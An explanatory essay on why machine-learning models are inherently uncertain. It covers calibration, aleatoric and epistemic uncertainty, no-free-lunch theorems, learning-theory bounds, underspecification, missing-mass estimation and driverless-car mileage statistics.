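# Why machine-learning models are inherently uncertain

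## What does it mean to call a model inherently uncertain?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions using a rule learned from examples. Classifiers sort inputs into categories such as "diseased" and "healthy". Other models forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, predict the next piece of text. Developers build all of them from a limited number of past cases, and people then use them on new ones. To call a model inherently uncertain is to claim that the past cases do not determine the right answers for some new ones, however good the engineering.

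### From examples to predictions

A program might use a photograph of the back of the eye to estimate whether a patient has a retinal disease. Its developers fit the model to a *training set*, a finite collection of examples such as 10,000 photographs, each with a doctor's diagnosis. They choose a family of mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure starts from arbitrary parameter values, runs the function on the training photographs, scores the errors with a loss function, which penalizes wrong and partly wrong outputs, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many rounds, the developers freeze the parameters. The model can then take a new photograph and output a number, such as an 80% chance of disease.

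The quantity that training lowers is the average loss on the training set,

R_emp(h) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h is a candidate rule, N the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ the i-th scan and its diagnosis, and ℓ the loss. The developers really care about R(h), the expected loss over all the scans the model might meet, and they cannot compute it, because it averages over cases they do not have. The rule with the lowest loss on the training set will normally differ from the rule with the lowest loss overall, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out. Doubt remains about which rule is best and about how well the chosen one will do.

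A machine-learning model is inherently uncertain because it comes from induction, the step from particular observations to a general rule. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that such models are "never provably correct but only hypothetical and therefore uncertain", and so are their predictions. A program for noughts and crosses can avoid this uncertainty by storing the best move for each of the few thousand positions that can arise. A program that classifies medical scans cannot, because there are too many possible images. Even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take more than 10^24,000 forms, so a new patient's scan will practically never match a stored one pixel for pixel. The program has to rely on a general rule learned from the old scans.

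### The basic vocabulary

A *distribution* is the pattern of how often each kind of input and outcome occurs in a given setting. Driving conditions in San Francisco include plenty of fog and practically no snow, so their distribution differs from that of Boston in January. *Generalisation* means performing well on cases that were not in the training set, as when a learner driver who has practised on a dozen streets copes with a thirteenth. *Confidence* is the probability a model assigns, or reports assigning, to its answer being right. A forecaster who predicts rain and gives it a 70% chance has 70% confidence in that forecast. *Abstention* is declining to answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or by passing the case to someone else, as a family doctor does when referring a patient to a specialist.

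*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. The eye-scan example comes from *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Suppose the program gives each of 100 scans an 80% chance of disease. If it is well calibrated, about 80 of those retinas are diseased. Chance alone could easily put the count anywhere from roughly 72 to 88, but a count of 60 would suggest overconfidence, and a count of 97 would suggest underconfidence.

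A single scan can't show whether the 80% was right, and calibration doesn't identify the 20 healthy patients. The number is still useful. Rudner and Toner compare a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease and one with a 30% chance. The program would label both "healthy", with 99.9% and 70% confidence, but a doctor would probably treat them very differently. Calibration alone doesn't make a program useful, though. If one in ten of a clinic's patients has the disease, a program that gives every patient a 10% chance, whatever the scan shows, is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor tell sick patients from healthy ones.

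The remaining terms divide uncertainty by its source. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, and the right information would reduce it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is what remains, given the available inputs, even for someone who knows the true distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two fifty-fifty guesses. Someone who knows no Swahili can only guess whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" until they check a dictionary. Someone calling a coin toss also has to guess, even if they know the coin is fair.

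A single probability does not distinguish uncertainty in the outcome itself from a lack of knowledge about it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a chance of 1/2, but so does someone who knows nothing about the coin and averages over every possible bias from 0 to 1, counting each as equally likely. Likewise, a 50% output for an eye scan may mean that the image itself is ambiguous or that the training set contained nothing like it. The difference may not matter to a doctor who must decide on the spot, but it matters a good deal if the doctor can order another test or the developers can collect more scans.

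### The argument, step by step

1. The training set is finite.
2. The world in which people use the model is larger and more varied than the training set.
3. The world goes on changing after the developers have collected their data.
4. Some inputs will therefore arrive for which the data do not settle the right output.
5. A model that returns an answer for every input must guess on those.
6. A system should show when it is guessing.

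Rudner and Toner's brief illustrates this reasoning with a self-driving car that is trained on data from San Francisco and then has to drive through a Boston winter. The snow is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution of data in training and in use. Engineers can prepare for the snow if they know the car will be used in Boston, but they can't do the same for situations nobody foresaw. There is no mathematical guarantee that a model will be as accurate or as well calibrated in those situations as it was in the laboratory.

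A model that sorts inputs into fixed categories guesses by default. A program that reads handwritten zip codes, for example, assigns a score to each of the ten digits, and the scores must add up to one, so it labels even a squashed bug on the page as a digit. Adding an eleventh option, "none of the above", would require training examples of everything that is not a digit, and developers have no such collection.

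The claim that the data leave some inputs unsettled is the step most open to attack, because data settle nothing without assumptions and can settle a lot with strong ones. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that a learner needs less data the more it can assume at the start, and needs none if the true model is already known. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) similarly concede in *JUCAL*, a paper on calibrating groups of classifiers, that confident predictions far outside the training data may be justified if the true relationship is known to be a straight line. One could therefore object that uncertainty is a result of weak assumptions and is not inherent. But a training set cannot confirm an assumption in regions where it has no examples, so the doubt moves from the prediction to the assumption. The user of the prediction is no better off unless another source, such as well-tested physics,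 supports the assumption.

Uncertainty is harder to bound when the world can change. A long run of tosses lets an observer estimate a coin's bias and put a margin of error around the estimate. But if somebody may swap the coin between tosses, an example Hüllermeier and Waegeman also use, the margin is useless for the next toss. Past data can bound the uncertainty only if we assume something about how the world may change.

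The recommendation that a system should show when it is guessing rests on facts about data and on the premise that a wrong answer does more harm without a warning than with one. Rudner and Toner supply such a premise by suggesting that a system that recognised its limits could be useful where it performs well and harmless elsewhere. They acknowledge that nobody can verify in advance that a system will recognise its limits under novel conditions. The argument also establishes only that some inputs will be unsettled, not what share of them, which could be one in ten or one in ten million.

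### Uncertain, wrong, and badly reported

A model can be uncertain, make errors, or report its uncertainty badly, and each can happen without the others. Discussions of unreliable AI often confuse the three. If the eye program gives a patient a 55% chance of disease and the patient turns out to have it, the program was uncertain but made no error. If it answers "diseased" for all 100 of the scans it rates at 80%, and about 20 of those answers are wrong, it made errors but reported its uncertainty accurately. A program that is right 99 times in 100 but gives every answer 60% confidence is rarely wrong but reports its uncertainty badly.

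The six-step argument supports only the claim that models are inherently uncertain. Errors occur when a model answers despite its uncertainty and guesses wrong. Why models report their uncertainty badly needs a separate explanation. Rudner and Toner attribute it partly to training, which aims for accurate outputs rather than calibrated probabilities, though they note that the usual loss function somewhat discourages confident mistakes on the training data.

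Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet misclassified, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 87.63%. These errors are not evidence of bad calibration, since a perfectly calibrated classifier should be wrong on about 17 of every 100 images to which it gives 83% confidence. Showing that the confidence was too high would require counting errors over many images.

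"Uncertain" can describe a situation in which the evidence leaves the answer open, or an output in which the model spreads its probability over several answers. Inherent uncertainty belongs to the situation. A model can output 99% even when the evidence leaves the answer wide open, and the output alone would not reveal this. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's probabilities express something like its beliefs, which need not match reality, and should be kept separate from both the model's performance and the real spread in the data. Trusting those probabilities therefore requires checking them against outcomes from outside the model.

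*On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* (Trivedi and Nord, 2025) calls the wider habit of computing uncertainty about one thing and using it to support claims about another "construct drift". In one of its examples, researchers treat the spread among several models' outputs as a stand-in for gaps in what the models have learned.

### The dispute over the two kinds

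Aleatoric uncertainty is defined "given the available inputs", and much of the debate over separating it from epistemic uncertainty concerns what happens when those inputs change. Heiss and colleagues describe a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Some houses with the same price and floor area sell in that time and others don't, so the uncertainty looks irreducible. Adding location as an input removes much of it. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so aleatoric uncertainty falls while epistemic uncertainty rises.

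A chatbot's inputs can change during a conversation. If a user asks when the bank closes without naming the bank, no amount of training would enable the chatbot to answer, but it can resolve the uncertainty by asking which bank the user means. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, conclude from such cases that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty loses its meaning in interactive settings.

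Researchers disagree about how much the line between inherent and reducible uncertainty depends on the analyst. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats it as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, "not a property of the world". That is persuasive for a die, because someone with enough microscopic information could predict how it will fall. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept the point for dice but reject it for radioactive decay, which under standard quantum mechanics no richer model could predict with certainty. The uncertainty in eye scans and house sales seems more like that of a die roll, which more information could reduce.

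Measurement adds a second quarrel. A common method trains several models on the same task, a so-called ensemble, and splits the uncertainty of their averaged prediction as follows:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the single models + disagreement between them.

The usual reading treats the models' average uncertainty as aleatoric and their disagreement as epistemic. Suppose two models each give an eye scan a 50% chance of disease. The total uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss, and all of it is aleatoric. If one model instead gives 100% and the other 0%, the averaged prediction is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but each model's own uncertainty is zero, so the total is entirely epistemic. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to several doctors who are all too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who flatly contradict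 each other.

Not everyone accepts this reading. Kirchhof and colleagues show that for a learner undecided between exactly these two extremes, some definitions make epistemic uncertainty as large as possible, while others make it nearly zero because training has already narrowed the candidates to two. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the supposedly separate kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the estimates, but the cause could be poor estimators as easily as a bad concept.

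*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises an objection with a short proof that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty and a much-cited definition of it. In the paper's example, all the training examples come from place A, where a fresh coin toss decides each label. At place B, every label equals the same hidden bit, 0 or 1, which one earlier toss fixed for good. A million examples from A leave the chances for B's label at fifty-fifty, but a single look at B reveals it. The standard measure classes this uncertainty as entirely epistemic. The definition calls uncertainty epistemic if it can be "explained away given enough data", and here more data from A never helps. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would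 reduce.

Sale and colleagues defend the split. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), they attribute its supposed failures to particular mathematical frameworks, not to the distinction itself. The paper itself derives the competing measures from the choice of model and loss function. Young's example arguably supports Sale and colleagues' view. Not knowing the hidden bit is clearly ignorance. The example refutes only the assumption that more of the same data must remove that ignorance, and a definition that refers to "the right further information" does not make that assumption.

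### Uncertainty about the domain

A 2026 position paper would add a third kind. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both take the input for granted. They concern the diagnosis given the scan, and leave out whether the scan is the sort of thing the model can handle. *Domain uncertainty* is doubt about the input itself. With x for the input, y for the output and D for the training data, the proposal is to model the joint probability

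p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D).

An ordinary classifier computes only the last factor. If somebody gives the eye program a photograph of a cat, that factor may still be 95% for "healthy". A good estimate of p(x | D) would be close to zero, which would reveal the mistake.

Aldomà and colleagues trained an ensemble of five models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% pictures of house numbers. The models did not disagree systematically more about the house numbers than about the familiar photographs. This is partly because disagreement among M models cannot exceed log M, about 1.61 in natural units for five models, however strange the input. Disagreement can also be zero if all five models are confidently wrong in the same way. Weighting the predictions by the true probability of each input gave a much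 better ranking of which answers to withhold, but no real system has access to that probability.

One objection the paper considers is that p(x | D) is very hard to estimate for images or text. Earlier researchers found that generative models sometimes gave foreign images a higher probability than familiar ones. A single joint number also doesn't show whether the cause is noise, thin data or a foreign input.

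It is less clear whether domain uncertainty should be a separate category. Haußmann and colleagues classify it as epistemic uncertainty because it is ignorance about where a model is valid. That seems right, since new data or recalibration can reduce it. However it is classified, a score that compares only the possible answers can miss an *out-of-distribution input*, which is an input of a kind that was absent or extremely rare in the training distribution.

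## What can a finite training set not settle?

Training examples do not fix the answer for a case that is not among them, even if the world stays exactly as it was during training and every new case is of a familiar kind. David Hume made the general point in 1739. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with bread. Bread has nourished us so far, so we expect it to nourish us tomorrow, but we can suppose without contradiction that it won't. Defending this expectation on the grounds that similar ones have usually come true is circular, because it again uses the past as a guide to the future.

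### Counting the rules that fit

Machine learning lets us quantify Hume's worry about induction. Suppose a clinic records whether each patient has each of ten symptoms, and a model must use these records to predict whether the patient has a certain disease. For simplicity, assume patients with the same symptoms always have the same diagnosis. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of symptoms. A labelling rule assigns a yes or a no to each combination, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules.

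A training set of 500 different combinations with their correct answers eliminates every rule that gets any of them wrong, leaving one rule in 2^500. That is still 2^524 rules, or about 5 × 10^157, and all of them fit the training set perfectly.

For any combination that is not in the training set, each surviving rule has a twin that differs only in its answer for that combination, so the twin fits the training set just as well. Exactly half of the surviving rules therefore give yes for that combination, and half give no. This is true whatever the 500 answers were, even if all of them were yes. Collecting more data reduces the number of open cases, but the surviving rules still split evenly on each one that remains. Even after 1,023 combinations, two rules are left, and they give opposite answers for the last combination.

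*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. The learner knows whether each of six kinds is tasty and must predict the other two, which could turn out in four ways. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in one. Every prediction method therefore averages 50% on those two kinds.

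### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns *off-training-set error*, the error rate on inputs that the training set does not contain. Write A for any learning algorithm, S for a training set, and L_off for this error rate. For questions with two possible answers,

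average of L_off(A(S)) = 1/2,

where the average runs over every possible way the world could assign answers to inputs, with equal weight on each, and over the training sets that each such world would produce. The result covers worlds in which the answers are partly random, and training sets of any size that leave some inputs out. It does depend on how we score mistakes. It holds if every wrong answer costs the same, and need not hold for other loss functions.

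The theorem applies even to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms. Developers set aside part of their data, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the part they set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. Wolpert showed that, loosely speaking, there are "as many" possible worlds in which anti-cross-validation does better as there are in which cross-validation does. Similarly, in the clinic, a learner that sees 500 yeses and predicts yes for everyone else does no better than one that predicts no. Averaged over the rules that fit the data, each makes 262 mistakes on the other 524 combinations.

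### Why learning works anyway

Learning works in practice, and nobody uses anti-cross-validation. The usual reply to Wolpert is that his average gives every labelling rule equal weight, although the rules are not equally likely in the actual world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who pointed out that equal weighting makes the answer for every unseen input a fresh coin toss, unrelated to the training set. Learning is then impossible by definition, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally badly.

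Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the reply precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so data with a pattern have low complexity, unlike random data. A labelling rule for the clinic is a string of 1,024 yeses and noes. By a standard counting argument, at most one such string in about 6 × 10^29 has a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string. Almost all the rules in Wolpert's average therefore have no pattern.

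Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks as file compressors to show that real labels often compress well, which random labels almost never do. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, a good code can store that label in about −log₂ p bits. A correct yes/no label that the network gives a probability of 90% therefore takes about 0.15 bits instead of 1. The labels compressed well on most of the tables they tried and on two standard collections of small photographs, even after they counted the size of the network itself.

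A learner can exploit such patterns if it starts with an *inductive bias*, a preference for some of the rules that fit the data over others. Suppose the learner in the clinic assumes that the diagnosis depends only on whether a single symptom is present. Only 20 rules are then possible. If the assumption is true and all combinations of symptoms are equally common, 12 random patients will eliminate every wrong rule more than 99% of the time. Those 12 examples then settle all 1,024 answers, whereas 500 examples settled only 500 without the assumption.

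Neural networks seem to be biased towards simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues took networks designed for photographs and trained them on tables of data about subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, turning each column into a pixel. The networks still predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another experiment, they measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to sequences of numbers. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate the sequence. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, comes from a short formula, (2 + i) × i.

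Even with random weights, before any training, the older model GPT-2 was far more likely to produce simple repeating strings than complicated ones. This bias toward simplicity can't have come from data. Training on text then made it stronger.

### Where the assumptions come from

Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the equal weighting in his theorem is a mathematical tool and not a belief about the world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems people actually give it. But knowing that the world is not uniformly random is not enough to choose an algorithm, since a non-uniform world could just as well favour a different one.

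Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert. To conclude that all algorithms are equivalent, he needs a reason for weighting all worlds equally, and he hasn't given one. They also argue that many standard algorithms make no assumption of their own about which rules are likely. Such an algorithm takes the data and a list of candidate rules as inputs, and the assumption is in the list. We can then judge the algorithm by how well it uses whatever list it receives. With enough data, picking the rule with the fewest training errors leads to the best rule on the list, while picking the one with the most errors leads to the worst. This is a good reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite, provided that future cases resemble past ones.

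Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem to me to have the better argument about equivalence, but the case for inherent uncertainty requires only a weaker claim than Wolpert's, which they accept: for any fixed method of getting from data to predictions, there are possible worlds in which it does badly and another method does well. The training set cannot establish whether we are in such a world.

If the 500 answers in the clinic follow a simple pattern, they are surely not coin tosses, but this does not show that the pattern holds for the unseen cases. Among the 2^524 surviving rules, some follow the pattern everywhere, and vastly more follow it for the 500 and then give any answers whatever for the rest. Both kinds fit the training set equally well, so preferring the first kind means assuming that the pattern continues.

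A better argument for simple rules is that they have worked on other problems, from flight delays to photographs, so they will probably work on this one. Sensible people do reason this way, but the argument is itself an induction, from past data sets to a new one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that anyone who keeps asking for justification soon leaves machine learning and returns to Hume's problem of induction. They add that deep learning is an awkward case for their own account, because it is hard to separate the algorithm from its list of candidate rules and therefore hard to identify the assumption that needs defending.

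Some assumptions are much better supported than others, but a model's confidence is still conditional on the assumptions it makes. Suppose the diagnosis depends on one of ten symptoms, except in patients who have all ten, for whom the answer is reversed. A training set of 12 random patients will include no such patient about 99 times in 100. A learner that assumes a single-symptom rule will then have only one possible rule left, assign it complete confidence, and be wrong about every patient with all ten symptoms.

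### What learning theory guarantees

If we are willing to make assumptions, there are theorems about how much data is enough. The simplest starts from a finite list H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. The learner picks any rule on the list that fits all its training examples. IISc's *Lecture-06*, teaching notes from the Indian Institute of Science, gives the number of examples that suffices:

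m = (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Here |H| is the number of rules on the list, ε is the error rate we will tolerate on new cases, and δ is the risk we accept of drawing a misleading training set.

The proof counts a rule as bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a bad rule gets m random examples all correct is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all m correct is less than |H| × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

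With 2^100 rules and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 7,400 examples. That is enough to find, with 99% probability, a rule that is at least 99% accurate among more than 10^30 candidates. So few examples are enough because the number of rules enters the formula only through its logarithm. For the 20 single-symptom rules in the clinic, the formula gives about 760, which is more than the dozen above because it must hold for any list of 20 rules and any mix of patients. A learner that assumes nothing and admits all 2^1,024 rules can only memorise, and for it the formula gives about 71,000 examples, roughly 70 times the number of different inputs.

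The theorem is consistent with Wolpert's result because its guarantee assumes that a correct rule is on the list. If answers were coin tosses, the chance that at least one of 2^100 rules fitted 7,400 different inputs would be about 2^−7,300, so the guarantee would almost never apply.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a bound for when no rule on the list is exactly right. On average, the rule with the fewest training errors will have an error rate within √(ln|H| / 2m) of the best rule on the list. With the same 2^100 rules and 7,400 examples, that is about 7 percentage points. Getting within one point takes nearly 350,000 examples. The bound only compares the chosen rule with the best on the list, which may itself be poor.

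Counting rules also breaks down for large neural networks. A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^32,000,000 different forms, and the first formula would then call for more than two billion examples. Goldblum and colleagues use a version that charges each rule for its own complexity instead of for the length of the whole list. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

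where R(h) and R_emp(h) are again the average losses on new cases and on the training set, here simply error rates, and K(h) is the length in bits of a suitable shortest description of the rule. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 50,000 examples and compresses to 1,000 bits. Its error rate on new cases is then at most about 8%, with 99% probability, however many weights it has. This is where a bias towards simple rules pays off. The bound is loose if the rule that fits the data turns out to be complicated.

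All of these guarantees require the new cases to come from the same distribution as the training examples. IISc lists this among the theory's basic assumptions. If the distribution changes, the formulas no longer bound the error, however large m is.

Even without any change, the guarantees limit how often a rule is wrong, but not which cases it gets wrong. If one patient in 1,000 has a particular combination of symptoms, a rule can misdiagnose every such patient and still be more than 99% accurate. The total share of such rare cases depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample.

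### Models that tie on the test

In practice, developers usually test their models on held-out examples from the same source as the training set and keep the one that scores best, rather than prove anything about them. This is a sound way to estimate accuracy on data from that source, even when developers compare many models. By Goldblum and colleagues' formula, someone who picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples can expect its true error rate to be within about 2.4 percentage points of the measured one. But the test can't distinguish between models that get the same score and would behave differently on other kinds of data.

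D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how often this happens. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out examples. Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/T per day, where β measures how readily the disease spreads and T is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference, which is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and T is ten days and when β is 0.7 and T is two days. Yet in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%. Even though the equations are exactly right, the early data fit both forecasts equally well. Epidemiologists get around this by getting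 T from another source, such as studies of patients.

In the main experiments, a large team based mostly at Google did the same with neural networks. It trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a training run's arbitrary choices, such as the starting weights. The team also gave BiT, a larger model already trained on some 300 million images, its final training on ImageNet 30 times, varying only the seed and the method of setting the starting weights for this stage. It then ran *stress tests* on two existing benchmarks: ImageNet-C, a set of degraded ImageNet test photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

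| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

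The fall in average accuracy is an effect of distribution shift. Underspecification shows up in the standard deviations, which measure how far apart the copies are. On the ordinary test, the ResNet-50 copies score almost the same. On pixelated images, the spread is more than 20 times as wide, and accuracies within two standard deviations of the average range from about 15% to 25%. A copy's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the degraded images. The seed matters much less for brightness changes and for ObjectNet.

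Copies of a model can disagree even when the test data come from the same source as the training data. On ordinary test photographs from that source, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the images on average, although their overall scores were nearly identical. For BiT, the figure was 6%. The training examples determined how accurate the model would be, but not which answer it would give for every photograph.

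The team found similar effects in medicine, including in a program that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training set. Accuracy varied more between copies on these images than on the ordinary test, by more than chance would easily explain, although only 287 images came from the new camera. Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that had checked both copies only on its old equipment would have had no reason to prefer either. The evidence from a program for skin conditions was weaker. Its accuracy seemed to vary more between copies for some skin types than for others, but sampling noise could account for most of that.

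The team made 100 versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, and trained them to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on stereotypes. The correlation between a version's guesses and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found about the same range across entirely different kinds of model.

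Training data can mislead a model. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions, because the marks did predict cancer in its training data. But misleading data should affect every copy of a model in much the same way. If some copies learn a shortcut and others with the same score don't, the data were compatible with both outcomes, and the seed determined which one each copy learned.

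With enough training data, networks trained from different seeds should give very similar answers, as Dietterich notes in the lecture slides *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (2024). But these networks share an inductive bias as well as a training set, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. If 50 learners in the clinic all assume that a single symptom decides the diagnosis, they will soon agree about every patient, including those with all ten symptoms.

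## How much of the world is missing from the data?

A training set contains evidence of its own missing mass, the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. This chance can be small even when many kinds are missing. A botanist may have overlooked a hundred rare species in a meadow, but if those species make up only 1% of the plants there, the missing mass is 1%.

### Estimating the missing mass

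Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the missing mass, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. Suppose someone collects 1,000 statements of people's birthdays from newspapers and websites, and 200 people's birthdays appear only once. The estimate is 200/1,000, so about 20% of further birthday statements should concern people who are not in the collection.

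We can use the collection to estimate how likely the next statement is to concern someone who is not yet in it. Take one of the 1,000 statements out at random and compare it with the other 999. It concerns a new person only if it was the only statement about that person, and the chance of picking such a statement is 200 in 1,000. If all the statements are independent draws from the same source, the next one to arrive has about the same chance of concerning a new person.

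The algebra is short. If kind k has probability p_k, then N draws all miss it with probability (1 − p_k)^N, so the expected missing mass is

Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^N.

Kind k appears exactly once with probability N p_k (1 − p_k)^(N−1). Adding these probabilities over all kinds and dividing by N gives the expected missing mass after N − 1 draws rather than N. For 1,000 draws, the two differ by less than 0.04 of a percentage point, whatever the probabilities are. Sampling luck matters more. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites proofs that the estimate is very likely to be within about 1/√N of the true missing mass, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 draws, 1/√N is about three percentage points.

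The estimate doesn't show which people are missing or how many. The 20% could be split among a few thousand obscure people or ten million even more obscure ones. The estimate also fails if the draws are not independent. Kalai and Vempala note that developers of language models usually remove duplicates from their training text. If our collector did the same, every person would appear once and the estimate would jump to 100%.

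### Why long tails close slowly

More data reduces the missing mass, but how quickly depends on how much of the total probability belongs to rare kinds. Words, surnames and many other things have a few common kinds and a *long tail* of rare ones. A standard model of this is a power law, where the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1. If a = 2, the tenth most common kind is 100 times rarer than the most common. If a = 1.1, it is only about 13 times rarer, and much more of the probability is in the tail.

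A kind whose probability is well above 1/N has almost certainly turned up in N draws, and a kind whose probability is well below 1/N almost certainly has not. The boundary is where k^(−a) is roughly 1/N, which means at a rank of about N^(1/a). The total probability of all kinds beyond rank k is proportional to k^(−(a−1)). Putting the boundary rank into that expression gives

missing mass ∝ N^(−(1 − 1/a)).

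With a = 2, ten times as much data multiplies the missing mass by 10^(−1/2), or 0.32, a cut of about two thirds. With a = 1.1 it multiplies it by 10^(−1/11), or 0.81, a cut of only about a fifth. Halving the missing mass takes four times the data in the first case and 2,048 times in the second. The full calculation, for an endless list of kinds, gives these values:

| Sample size | Missing mass if a = 2 | Missing mass if a = 1.1 |
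|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 48% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 32% |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 17% |

Kalai and Vempala note that in power-law data, the fraction of distinct kinds that appear exactly once often stays constant as the data set grows. Under the law above, this fraction approaches 1/a, which is half of the kinds in the sample when a = 2 and about 91% when a = 1.1. Larger collections therefore keep gaining new one-offs, even though one-offs make up a shrinking share of the entries.

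The Good–Turing estimate for an existing sample doesn't require a power law, but forecasting how much a larger sample would help requires one, or a similar assumption, about kinds that nobody has seen. The common kinds may fit a = 1.1 very well even if the rare ones run out much sooner than that power law predicts.

### How many miles are enough?

Sometimes the worry is about a particular rare event, such as a fatal crash. In 2016 RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether test drives could show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no worse.

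We can derive the figure in two lines. If the death rate per mile is r, the chance of driving M miles without a death is (1 − r)^M, or very nearly e^(−rM). Setting this chance to 5% gives

M = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet with a death rate above the human one would have less than a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so they would have at least one 95% of the time, and even a fleet ten times as safe would have at least one about a quarter of the time. A single death raises the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles.

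Driverless fleets have only recently covered such distances. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the total above 300 million in October, according to the Chinese news item *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis had only passed 10 million miles by early December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving.

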